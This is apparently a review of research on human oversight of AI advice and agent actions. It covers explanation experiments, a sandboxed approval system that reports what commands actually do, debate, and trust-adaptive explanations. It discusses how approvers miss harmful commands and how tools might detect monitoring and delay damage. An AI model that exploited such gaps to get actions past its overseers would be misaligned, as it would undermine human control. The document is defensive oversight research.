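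Guo and colleagues reject the claim that explanations must be verifiable to help. Information can improve a decision even if it is merely correlated with the truth. For instance, people who learn that an AI is unreliable on a certain type of case may make better use of their own knowledge, even though they haven't verified any particular answer. The warning sign in the worked example supports this view. It didn't verify that an action was unsafe, since 89% of the actions that showed it were safe, but it cut the expected loss by more than a third. Fok and Weld could reply that their standard is higher, because it requires the person and the AI together to outperform either one alone. But any reduction in loss matters to an overseer, so Guo and colleagues have the better standard for oversight. Verification is still the most reliable way to reduce loss, because a person who can check a fact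 doesn't need to know how often similar signs are misleading.

Verification that takes a lot of work can also sometimes be split into easier checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a conference organiser who needs to know whether a long schedule contains conflicts. The organiser can pick requirements at random and compare them with the records of speakers and rooms, instead of following an argument that the schedule has no conflicts. If there are *J* requirements and at least one is violated, each random check has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing the problem, whatever the AI says in the schedule's defence. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass.

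Checking requirements at random saves little over checking them all when there is only one conflict among many. It works better where each check has a good chance of catching an error, as with certain randomised tests of matrix multiplication. People also make mistakes when they check. If someone carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, ten checks guarantee only a 60% chance of accepting a true claim. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks can beat one large one, but they assume the levels of mental effort in their example, and their simulations had no human participants. They also cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. Judgements of the steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

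In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on whether language models' own justifications help people check answers. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without a justification. They then averaged the raters' accuracy with the justification across the groups, weighting each equally, so a rater who accepted every answer would score 50%. Most of the raters were language models. In a small test with people, 19 students judged answers to mathematics problems correctly 84% of the time without a justification and 81% with one.

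The score rose when Zhu and colleagues added information from outside the justification. For mathematics, they had the model compare its answer with its other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions they added the results of external fact-checking. Rewriting the justifications in a different style did not raise the score, and neither did wording that matched the model's real confidence. They also found that training small models on preferences between answers could make mistakes harder to spot, which they attribute to more fluent writing. As with the fluent rationale in the worked example, better prose does not help an overseer tell right answers from wrong ones if both have it.

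### Identical commands with different effects

The first thing to check in an approval prompt is usually the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can be insufficient even for a perfect reader. A user asks an agent to remove the products of an earlier build and compile the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which matches the request. But `make clean`, like `npm test`, runs whatever the project has stored under that name, here in a file called a Makefile. The same command deletes only a folder of build products in one workspace but deletes the source code and the project's history in another.

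An overseer who sees only the request and the command sees the same text in both workspaces, so the text is no evidence of whether this workspace is the dangerous one. Being stricter or more lenient only changes whether the overseer blocks both commands or approves both. To tell the two cases apart, the overseer must learn what the command will do in this workspace.

Wu and colleagues tested this with a language model as the approver. They built 102 dangerous tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool, for example to deploy a project, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file that the request never mentioned. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, differing only in the code inside the tool. They varied how much context the approver received and, in some conditions, added either predicted or observed effects of the command. The same model produced the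 predictions by reading the command and the files it referred to before deciding. A system called Caper produced the observations by running the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and recording what it did, then undid everything if the approver said no.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
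| Full dialogue and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Without any approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Showing the approver the full dialogue reduced harm more than showing the command alone, but the approver also blocked more of the harmless twins. Most of this seems to be a greater readiness to block, since the dialogue didn't show what the tool would do unless the agent had already inspected it. Predictions reduced harm further but didn't get any of the blocked twins approved. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction left the approver uncertain. The approver blocked every harmless twin when the tool was a compiled program, which the model couldn't read to make its prediction, but it also blocked about half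 of them when the code was readable.

This is the reverse of the worked example. Here the approver often blocked by default, so reassurance had value, provided it was convincing and appeared only when the tool was harmless. Observed effects met both conditions. The difference in harm between predicted and observed effects was 4 tasks against 8, which could easily be chance.

The detail in the report of effects also mattered. The report listed lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to the network, output, and whether passwords or keys were read. For small text files, it also showed which lines had changed. When Wu and colleagues removed those lines from the report, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. All of the increase came from tools that overwrote files, with 10 such tasks ending in harm, compared with 3 when the lines were shown. A list of affected files makes a deletion clear, but it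 may show an overwritten file only as a change in size. More detail is not always better. In another set of tests, the raw record of a typical command was 62.5 kilobytes, mostly routine activity, and Caper cut it to less than one kilobyte.

In one case, a command to update a database also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because data seemed to be disappearing without a backup. The decrease in size changed the decision, though a smaller database doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

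An approver still has to interpret what it sees. When a weaker model was the approver, showing it observed effects reduced blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model seems to have become more willing to approve actions without noticing the damage. Approvers also need context, because a user may ask for a deletion that would be a disaster in another task, and a list of effects can't show whether the user wants it. In the last row of the table, the approver did best without the user's request because the hidden damage was never something the user wanted.

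Caper also reduced harm on 682 tasks with more varied dangers, including leaked credentials and weakened security settings. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, and 19.7% with no approval. The approvers in these tests were automated. People may read statements of consequences differently, and other experiments have tested such statements on them.

Running a command in advance gives limited evidence of what it will do. A tool may behave differently the second time, or detect that it is being monitored and delay the damage. Some actions can't be tried out at all, because restoring the local workspace doesn't unsend an email or recover a record deleted from another company's server. Caper therefore cuts off the network and reports the attempted connection, its destination and the files the program had read beforehand. The approver has to judge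 from these what the program would have sent.

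## Experiments that add an explanation to AI advice

Most experiments on AI advice compare three groups. One answers a set of questions alone, one also sees an AI's answers, and one sees the answers with an explanation of each. The researcher makes sure some of the AI's answers are wrong, then measures how often people accept the right answers and the wrong ones. For an overseer, these would be the legitimate-approval rate and the unsafe-approval rate.

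Overall accuracy can rise even if people judge the advice no better. Say the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and people accept a share *R* of its right answers and *W* of its wrong ones. If each question has two possible answers, people's accuracy is

*aR* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *W*).

If an explanation raises both *R* and *W* by 10 points and the AI is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by 5 points, even though people accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

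Much of the early evidence in favour of explanations has this weakness. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at earlier studies in which explanations had made people more accurate, and found that the AI alone would have done better. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, for instance, people scored 51% alone and 75% with help, but the AI scored 87%.

For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, and about 100 completed each version. Two of the tasks used the product reviews that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, one set about beer and one about books. The third used logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

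Everyone who got the AI's answer also saw its confidence, and some people also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a passage highlighted by software or a researcher, and for logic questions it was a short written argument. Some explanations also supported the AI's second choice. The reanalysis showed that adding an explanation to the answer and confidence barely changed overall accuracy on the reviews. Adding one also made no significant difference to accuracy on the logic questions.

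On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's first choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Since a beer review could only be positive or negative, people must have accepted more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

The book reviews were an exception, because the same type of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were mostly on reviews people found easy. Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, so they may have noticed these mistakes and started to trust the AI less.

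People also liked some explanations that didn't help them. On beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful when it showed highlights picked by a researcher and gave its second choice only if it was unsure, compared with 57% when it gave its confidence but no explanation.

### Pooling the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, estimates that shortfall at 0.35. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and suggest that researchers may want to pay less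 attention to explanations.

This is a reason to expect little from a typical explanation, but it is weaker evidence about the best ones. The analysis groups all kinds of explanation together, and the experiments differ in many other ways. It also measures overall performance, so an explanation that led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones could appear to have no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features of an experiment, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

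Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI.

### More correct decisions without better judgement

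*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) shows how an explanation can improve a score while doing little to help people spot errors. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, which was right about 75% of them. Half the participants also got a written explanation. Separately, half saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

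The main measure was "appropriate reliance", defined here as the share of final decisions that were correct. The table splits it into its parts. The *d′* column, calculated from the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, shows how well people told the two apart.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 62.4% | 0.27 |
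| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 0.35 |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 62.8% | 0.31 |
| Separate conclusions as well | 74.7% | 64.2% | 65.0% | 0.30 |

Explanations raised acceptance of right advice by 4.7 points. Three quarters of the advice was right, so this added 3.5 points to the score. Explanations also reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 40.0% to 37.7%, but only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so this lowered the score by 0.6 points. The net gain was 2.9 points. If the AI had been right less than about a third of the time, the same two changes would have lowered the score.

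The small rise in *d′* could easily be chance, though it might mean that explanations helped people slightly to tell right advice from wrong. Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of explanations on acceptance between right and wrong advice. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, well above any group in the experiment.

Showing people the separate conclusions didn't help them tell right advice from wrong. When the two conclusions agreed, seeing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered the share of errors people caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. People seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was no more likely to be right when the conclusions agreed. Both conclusions also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. An overseer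 might be misled in the same way if told that a second copy of the agent's model had also approved an action.

### When explanations do reduce over-reliance

The main opposing evidence comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. Someone given an AI's answer can solve the task themselves, check the answer, or simply accept it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier. In earlier experiments, they say, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task unaided, so people had little reason to check.

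They tested this on 731 people with a simulated AI that predicted which of four exits led out of a maze. It was right 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy without it. In most versions, the explanation was a highlighted path to the chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
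| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right…") | 340 | Over-reliance was higher with written directions, and no lower than with no explanation |
| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286 | Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus for each correct maze, $0.01 or $0.50 | 114 | The larger bonus reduced over-reliance |
| Payment for mazes with and without the path | 76 | People gave up more money for a path in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlights than for written directions |

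Some participants appear in more than one comparison. Only 15 people saw the blue path, so its perfect result is weaker evidence than it looks. The finding that the highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes is more secure, because the bonus experiment repeated it with new participants. Accuracy in the large mazes also rose, so people weren't just rejecting more of the AI's advice regardless of whether it was right.

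The cost-benefit account could also explain the results of Bansal and colleagues. The reviews may have been so easy that an explanation saved no work, and the arguments for the logic questions may have been too hard to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed this after the fact, but their own experiments support the general idea. In those experiments, every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules, an advantage few real systems could offer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations, and that ordinary highlights don't necessarily show whether an answer is true.

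*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested highlights of that ordinary kind. The researchers asked 200 people to work out someone's profession from a short biography, choosing from five options that included close pairs such as physician and surgeon. All participants saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw which words had most influenced it. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. Among the biographies that the AI got wrong, about 92% of people without AI had picked the same profession on the easiest, and about 47% on the hardest.

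For easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and for the hardest ones people accepted slightly more wrong answers with highlights than without. Zhang and colleagues think people need a fairly clear idea of the answer before they can use highlights to check the AI. The effect varied significantly with difficulty, but this result is based on only 14 biographies. When the researchers grouped these into easy, medium and hard, and compared each group of participants with decisions made without AI, the differences were no longer significant. They also analysed only cases where the AI was wrong, and the highlights may have made people more suspicious of right answers too.

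Explanations helped with hard mazes in one study and easy biographies in the other, but the two tasks are hard for different reasons. A large maze takes a long time to solve, and showing the path removes most of that work. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits more than one profession, and highlighting a few words doesn't settle which is right. An overseer can face both kinds of difficulty. A long script is like the large maze if the explanation points to the line that deletes a file, because the overseer can check that line. Deciding whether "clean up the PR" gave the agent permission to overwrite the project's history is more like the hard biography, and the agent's reasons for thinking it did may not help.

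### Wrong explanations and unread ones

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The AI was always right, but for one group its explanations described features of the wrong style. A quarter of the participants had no AI. Everyone then classified more buildings without help.

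| Group | Accuracy during the task | Accuracy afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| AI answer, correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| AI answer, incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

All the advice was right, so accuracy during the task is also the share of advice that people accepted. People rejected 14.0% of the advice when the explanations were wrong and 7.5% when they were correct, a significant difference. Similarly, a wrong explanation in an approval prompt might lead the overseer to block a harmless action. But wrong explanations were not significantly worse than no explanation, and the experiment can't show how they affect people's ability to catch bad advice, because it included none.

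Spitzer and colleagues call the harm from wrong explanations a misinformation effect, and argue that it lasts after the AI is gone. Their evidence that it lasts is mixed. People who had seen wrong explanations did worse afterwards than people who had seen correct ones, but not significantly. When the AI was taken away, their accuracy also fell about as much as that of people who had seen no explanations. The better evidence is that people who had seen wrong explanations described the three styles less accurately than people who had seen only the AI's answers (54.6% against 62.4%), though they weren't significantly worse at this than people who had never had the AI.

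An explanation, right or wrong, has less effect if people don't read it closely. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. For one student, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to pick the clearly wrong answer. Of the participants shown this instruction, 87% did not follow it.

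Some participants may have read the instruction and ignored it, since it contradicted both the AI and the data. The case was also the easiest in the set, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. When the AI agreed with them, people spent only about half as long on its suggestion as when it disagreed. Similarly, overseers have probably half decided to approve a routine-looking command before they reach the explanation, so they may skim a warning that the script behind `npm test` has changed.

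People who initially disagreed with the AI were not especially good at using its advice either. Among the 283 participants analysed, those whose first choice differed from the AI's switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Written explanations were particularly persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

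### Are crowdworkers the problem?

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were recruited online and paid a small amount to solve a series of small problems. They had little to gain from being careful, and nothing bad happened if they were wrong. Perhaps they accepted the AI's answers because they wanted to finish. If so, people with something at stake would use the same explanations better.

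There is some support for this. The larger bonus in the maze experiments reduced over-reliance, so part of what researchers measure depends on how much people care about being right. In many of the other experiments, participants earned little or nothing extra for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues paid a penny for each one, and Mishra and colleagues paid everyone the same. Spillner and colleagues found that participants spent under five seconds on the AI's suggestion in 45% of cases, and considered whether online recruitment was unsuitable for their study.

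However, low pay can't explain everything. Bansal and colleagues paid extra for scoring above 90% on reviews, while always following the AI would have scored about 84%. Explanations still led people to accept more of the AI's wrong answers about beer reviews. The maze participants mostly worked for a flat fee, yet they caught many more of the AI's errors when these were easy to see. In the study of university students, people online were about as accurate as those in an earlier laboratory test. The quickest final decisions were, if anything, more accurate than the slowest, perhaps because people answered easy cases faster.

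Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference between types of participant, though their analysis would have trouble detecting one because so much else differed too. Session length is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied it on its own. Mishra and colleagues used only 16 listings and made participants spend at least 20 seconds on each, but the participants still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

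Low motivation affects people with and without an explanation alike, so the objection casts more doubt on the amount of over-reliance in these experiments than on the comparisons between explanations. Low motivation could still distort the comparisons if an explanation helps only those who study it carefully, and the experiments can't rule that out.

Someone supervising a coding agent may approve one small action after another with little thought, so the artificial setting of these experiments is closer to real oversight than it first seems. Overseers have more reason than crowdworkers to take care, since their own files may be at risk. But in every experiment except the study of buildings, the AI gave wrong advice between 16% and 35% of the time. An overseer who meets bad actions far less often has less reason to keep checking.

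## Experiments that compare explanation formats

When an AI argues for its own answer, people tend to accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. An interface could instead show the evidence without the argument, present the case for and against the answer, or point out what to look at and leave the conclusion to the overseer. It could also make the overseer pause, or state how sure the AI is.

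### Sources and raw evidence

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time, though nobody told them this. The answer came with a written explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

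| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative *d′* (calculated here from the acceptance rates) means people accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible.

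Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6, but people took 11 to 30 seconds longer per question. When people got both an explanation and sources, they accepted nearly as many wrong answers as they did with no help.

It is less clear how the sources helped, because most people didn't read them. Participants opened a link in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and 20% for those who had none. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. Some participants treated missing links as a warning sign, and 29 said they had disagreed with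 Theta for that reason. That cue would disappear if every answer came with links.

The sources were also unusually good. They came from a separate AI search engine and were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so anyone who read them had a fair chance of finding the mistake. If an agent chooses the evidence for its own action, that evidence may not include the fact that counts against the action.

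People read more of the evidence when it is easier to reach. *Show me the evidence* put two documents in the same window as an AI's verdict on a claim, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research, a choice a little like approving or blocking an action. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read neither.

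The group with neither explanation accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The group given an explanation of the verdict accepted 76% and 39%, and the group given an explanation of the uncertainty accepted 71% and 32%. None of these differences was significant, and *d′* was about 1.0 in all three groups. Everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped, but it does suggest that a rationale adds little once people have the evidence. People may also check less when they have a rationale, since 83% of those without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

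### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

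The researchers didn't plant these contradictions, and the three questions may have been easier for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so we also don't know whether a contradiction in an otherwise correct explanation would make people distrust it. Still, the finding is a reason not to edit an agent's explanation before the overseer sees it, because a second model that smooths out the text could remove a contradiction that would have helped the overseer spot an error.

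Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed this experiment and others on AI mistakes. They think sources help by making an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make the answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

### Arguments for and against

Another remedy is to have the AI argue both sides. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, all written to be hard to verify. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation. A second group saw two paragraphs by ChatGPT without a verdict, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The other three groups saw ten Wikipedia passages, those passages with the explanation, or only the claim.

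| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two arguments made people's judgements 21 percentage points more accurate on the claims ChatGPT got wrong and 14 points less accurate on those it got right. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so overall accuracy fell by about 6 points. If all mistakes are equally bad, showing both arguments would be worthwhile only with an AI that is right less than 60% of the time.

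Suppose, as in the earlier example, that approving a harmful action is 20 times as bad as blocking a good one. If two-sided arguments changed an overseer's decisions by the same amounts, they would be worth having only when more than about 3% of actions were harmful. In that example 2% were, so the good actions blocked would still outweigh the harm prevented.

Some of the effect may have come from hiding the verdict, since people who saw both arguments had nothing to defer to. They mostly went with whichever argument seemed stronger, which fails when the AI can make a good case for something false. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT's paragraph in favour repeated that he was third, and some people believed it. In about a quarter of the explanations people gave for their decisions, they said that the two paragraphs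 had agreed. This happened because ChatGPT couldn't or wouldn't argue the false side. The model is now obsolete, and a stronger one would probably reveal the right answer this way less often.

People who read the Wikipedia passages judged the claims ChatGPT got wrong about as accurately as people who read the two arguments, and they judged the other claims somewhat more accurately. Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1 minute for the one-sided explanation. People given both the passages and the one-sided explanation again caught fewer of ChatGPT's errors than people given only the passages, but each group had only 16 people, so this could be chance.

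### Debate

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and respond to each other, and a judge decides who is right. Researchers proposed this as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare it with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is correct about half the time.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged claims about the disease on their own, questioned either two debaters or a single adviser, and then judged the claims again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and went from 61% to 60% with the single adviser.

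The second result averages cases where the adviser was right, in which people answered correctly 84% of the time, with cases where it was wrong, in which they did so 37% of the time. Debate was therefore much better than a wrong adviser and clearly worse than a right one. If people had kept reacting in the same way, a single adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate. Much of debate's advantage in such experiments comes from comparing it with an adviser that is right only half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which stronger advisers of this kind made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more.

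People with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser. The two formats had similar effects on sceptics. A session took about 11 minutes on average, which might be acceptable before deleting a database but not before every command.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect on questions about unfamiliar science and technology. Among the 92 people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, 21% switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 4% switched from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, 20% switched to the right answer and 23% to the wrong one. Yet their confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points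 for those who read the debate.

The debate group had more room to improve because it started below chance. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. After reading, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in one group and from 50% to 54% in the other, but neither change was statistically significant. The true benefit is therefore probably smaller than 17 points. Discussion afterwards did not clearly improve accuracy, but pooling people's separate judgements did. When Carro and colleagues put people into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 65% of the time.

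Debate is less reliable when the judge is a model. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

Earlier results suggest that a second argument is useful when the debaters have information the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues report that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In the earlier example of deleting 14 branches, an opposing argument would help if it revealed that three of them hold work that exists nowhere else. A general warning that deletions can be risky wouldn't help, because it would apply equally to a safe deletion.

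### Pointers and questions without a verdict

An interface can leave out the AI's conclusion and show the overseer only a question, such as whether any of the branches contain unsaved work, or a pointer to the three branches that deserve a look. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tested pointers of this kind on people who had to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a short social media post. The pointers all began with "Look for" and never stated a conclusion.

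Pointers from an untrained model barely improved people's decisions, which were right 51% of the time with the pointers and 50% with only the text. Shu and colleagues then trained the model to write pointers that led people to the right decision. They collected about 21,000 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and used these decisions to build a simulator that predicts how likely a person is to judge a text correctly after reading particular pointers. They then rewarded the model for pointers that scored well with the simulator.

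In a new experiment with 1,277 people, those who saw the trained pointers were right 64% of the time. They recognised 61% of the AI-written texts, up from 45% with the text alone, and 67% of the human-written ones, up from 55%. This raised *d′*, a measure of how well people told the two apart, from about 0 to 0.7. Accuracy stayed at 55% or below when the researchers instead trained the model on which explanations people preferred, or used a language model's decisions in place of people's. The method also improved people's accuracy at guessing a US politician's party from a speech, from 51% to 62%.

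However, the pointers may hint at the answer. For example, a pointer could describe the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too" in one post as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI wrote it, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a person did. For AI-written texts, 81% of the trained pointers drew attention to signs of AI authorship, compared with less than 40% for the other methods. People may have learned to rely on the hints instead of the text. The experiment didn't separate cases where the pointers hinted at the right answer from cases where they hinted at the wrong one, so it can't show whether people over-rely on them. The method also needs thousands of decisions with known correct answers, which would be expensive to collect for agent actions.

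### Deciding first, pausing and asking for more

Some designs change how people use an explanation without changing the explanation itself. The best known are cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept advice, for example by having them give their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several of these functions in 2021 on decisions about nutrition, and researchers widely cite the functions as a way to reduce over-reliance. Shu and colleagues note that the design that helped most also got the worst ratings.

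It is harder for an overseer to decide before seeing the agent's proposal, because the proposal is what the overseer must judge. But someone who asked for a clean-up could write down what the agent should delete before seeing what it proposes to delete.

A simpler option is to make people wait. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people answered 30 science questions. For each one, they chose an answer, saw the AI's, and made a final choice. They then learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10. In one group, anyone whose trust was above 8 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's advice. This reduced over-reliance, and under-reliance didn't rise enough to cancel the benefit. In another group, anyone whose trust was below 5 saw a message for 10 seconds saying that the AI was thinking. This made no clear difference. Waiting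 seems to help when people spend the time looking at the advice.

Less evidence supports letting people ask for more explanation. In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each. They then answered again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three, they changed from a wrong answer to a right one, but confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in only 8.

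### Matching the explanation to the person's trust

The same experiments by Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether an AI should explain itself differently to people who trust it too little and people who trust it too much. Laypeople answered the science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms. When a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, trust made a large difference to whether the doctor switched. Doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% at other times. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times.

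The researchers therefore showed a supporting explanation only when trust was below 5, and reasons why the AI might be wrong only when it was above 8. For both laypeople and doctors, the supporting explanations reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13 to 31%, and the opposing ones reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10 to 23%. Showing either kind every time worked less well, and the doctors became less accurate when they always saw supporting explanations.

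Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but the approach also worked for laypeople with a real language model. When trust was high, people accepted wrong answers 42% of the time, down from 56%. When trust was low, they rejected right answers 44% of the time, down from 65%. This is one of the few results in which changing the format reduced both kinds of mistake.

There are several reasons for caution. The groups had only 20 or 30 people. In the tests with the simulated AI, people who got a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before making a final choice, and the wait may explain part of the effect. The simulated AI was right 64% or 71% of the time, so low trust was often a mistake. If an overseer distrusts an agent because it has just done something alarming, a reassuring explanation is the wrong response. The system also needs a measure of how much the person trusts it. Srinivasan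 and Thomason asked participants directly, and got poor results when they tried to infer trust from behaviour. Their participants also learned the right answer after every question, which overseers often don't.

### Stated uncertainty

To apply the threshold rule, an overseer needs a trustworthy estimate of the chance that an action is harmful. People respond to such numbers. In *Show me the evidence*, participants used 63% of the verdicts that the AI gave with high certainty and 47% of those it gave with low certainty. However, the researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, which meant that the number was no guide to whether a verdict was right in this experiment.

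The written account of the uncertainty made no significant difference to the acceptance rates above, although it was meant to be more useful than the number alone because it showed where the documents supported or contradicted each other. Some people found these accounts confusing, perhaps because they listed reasons both for and against being certain.

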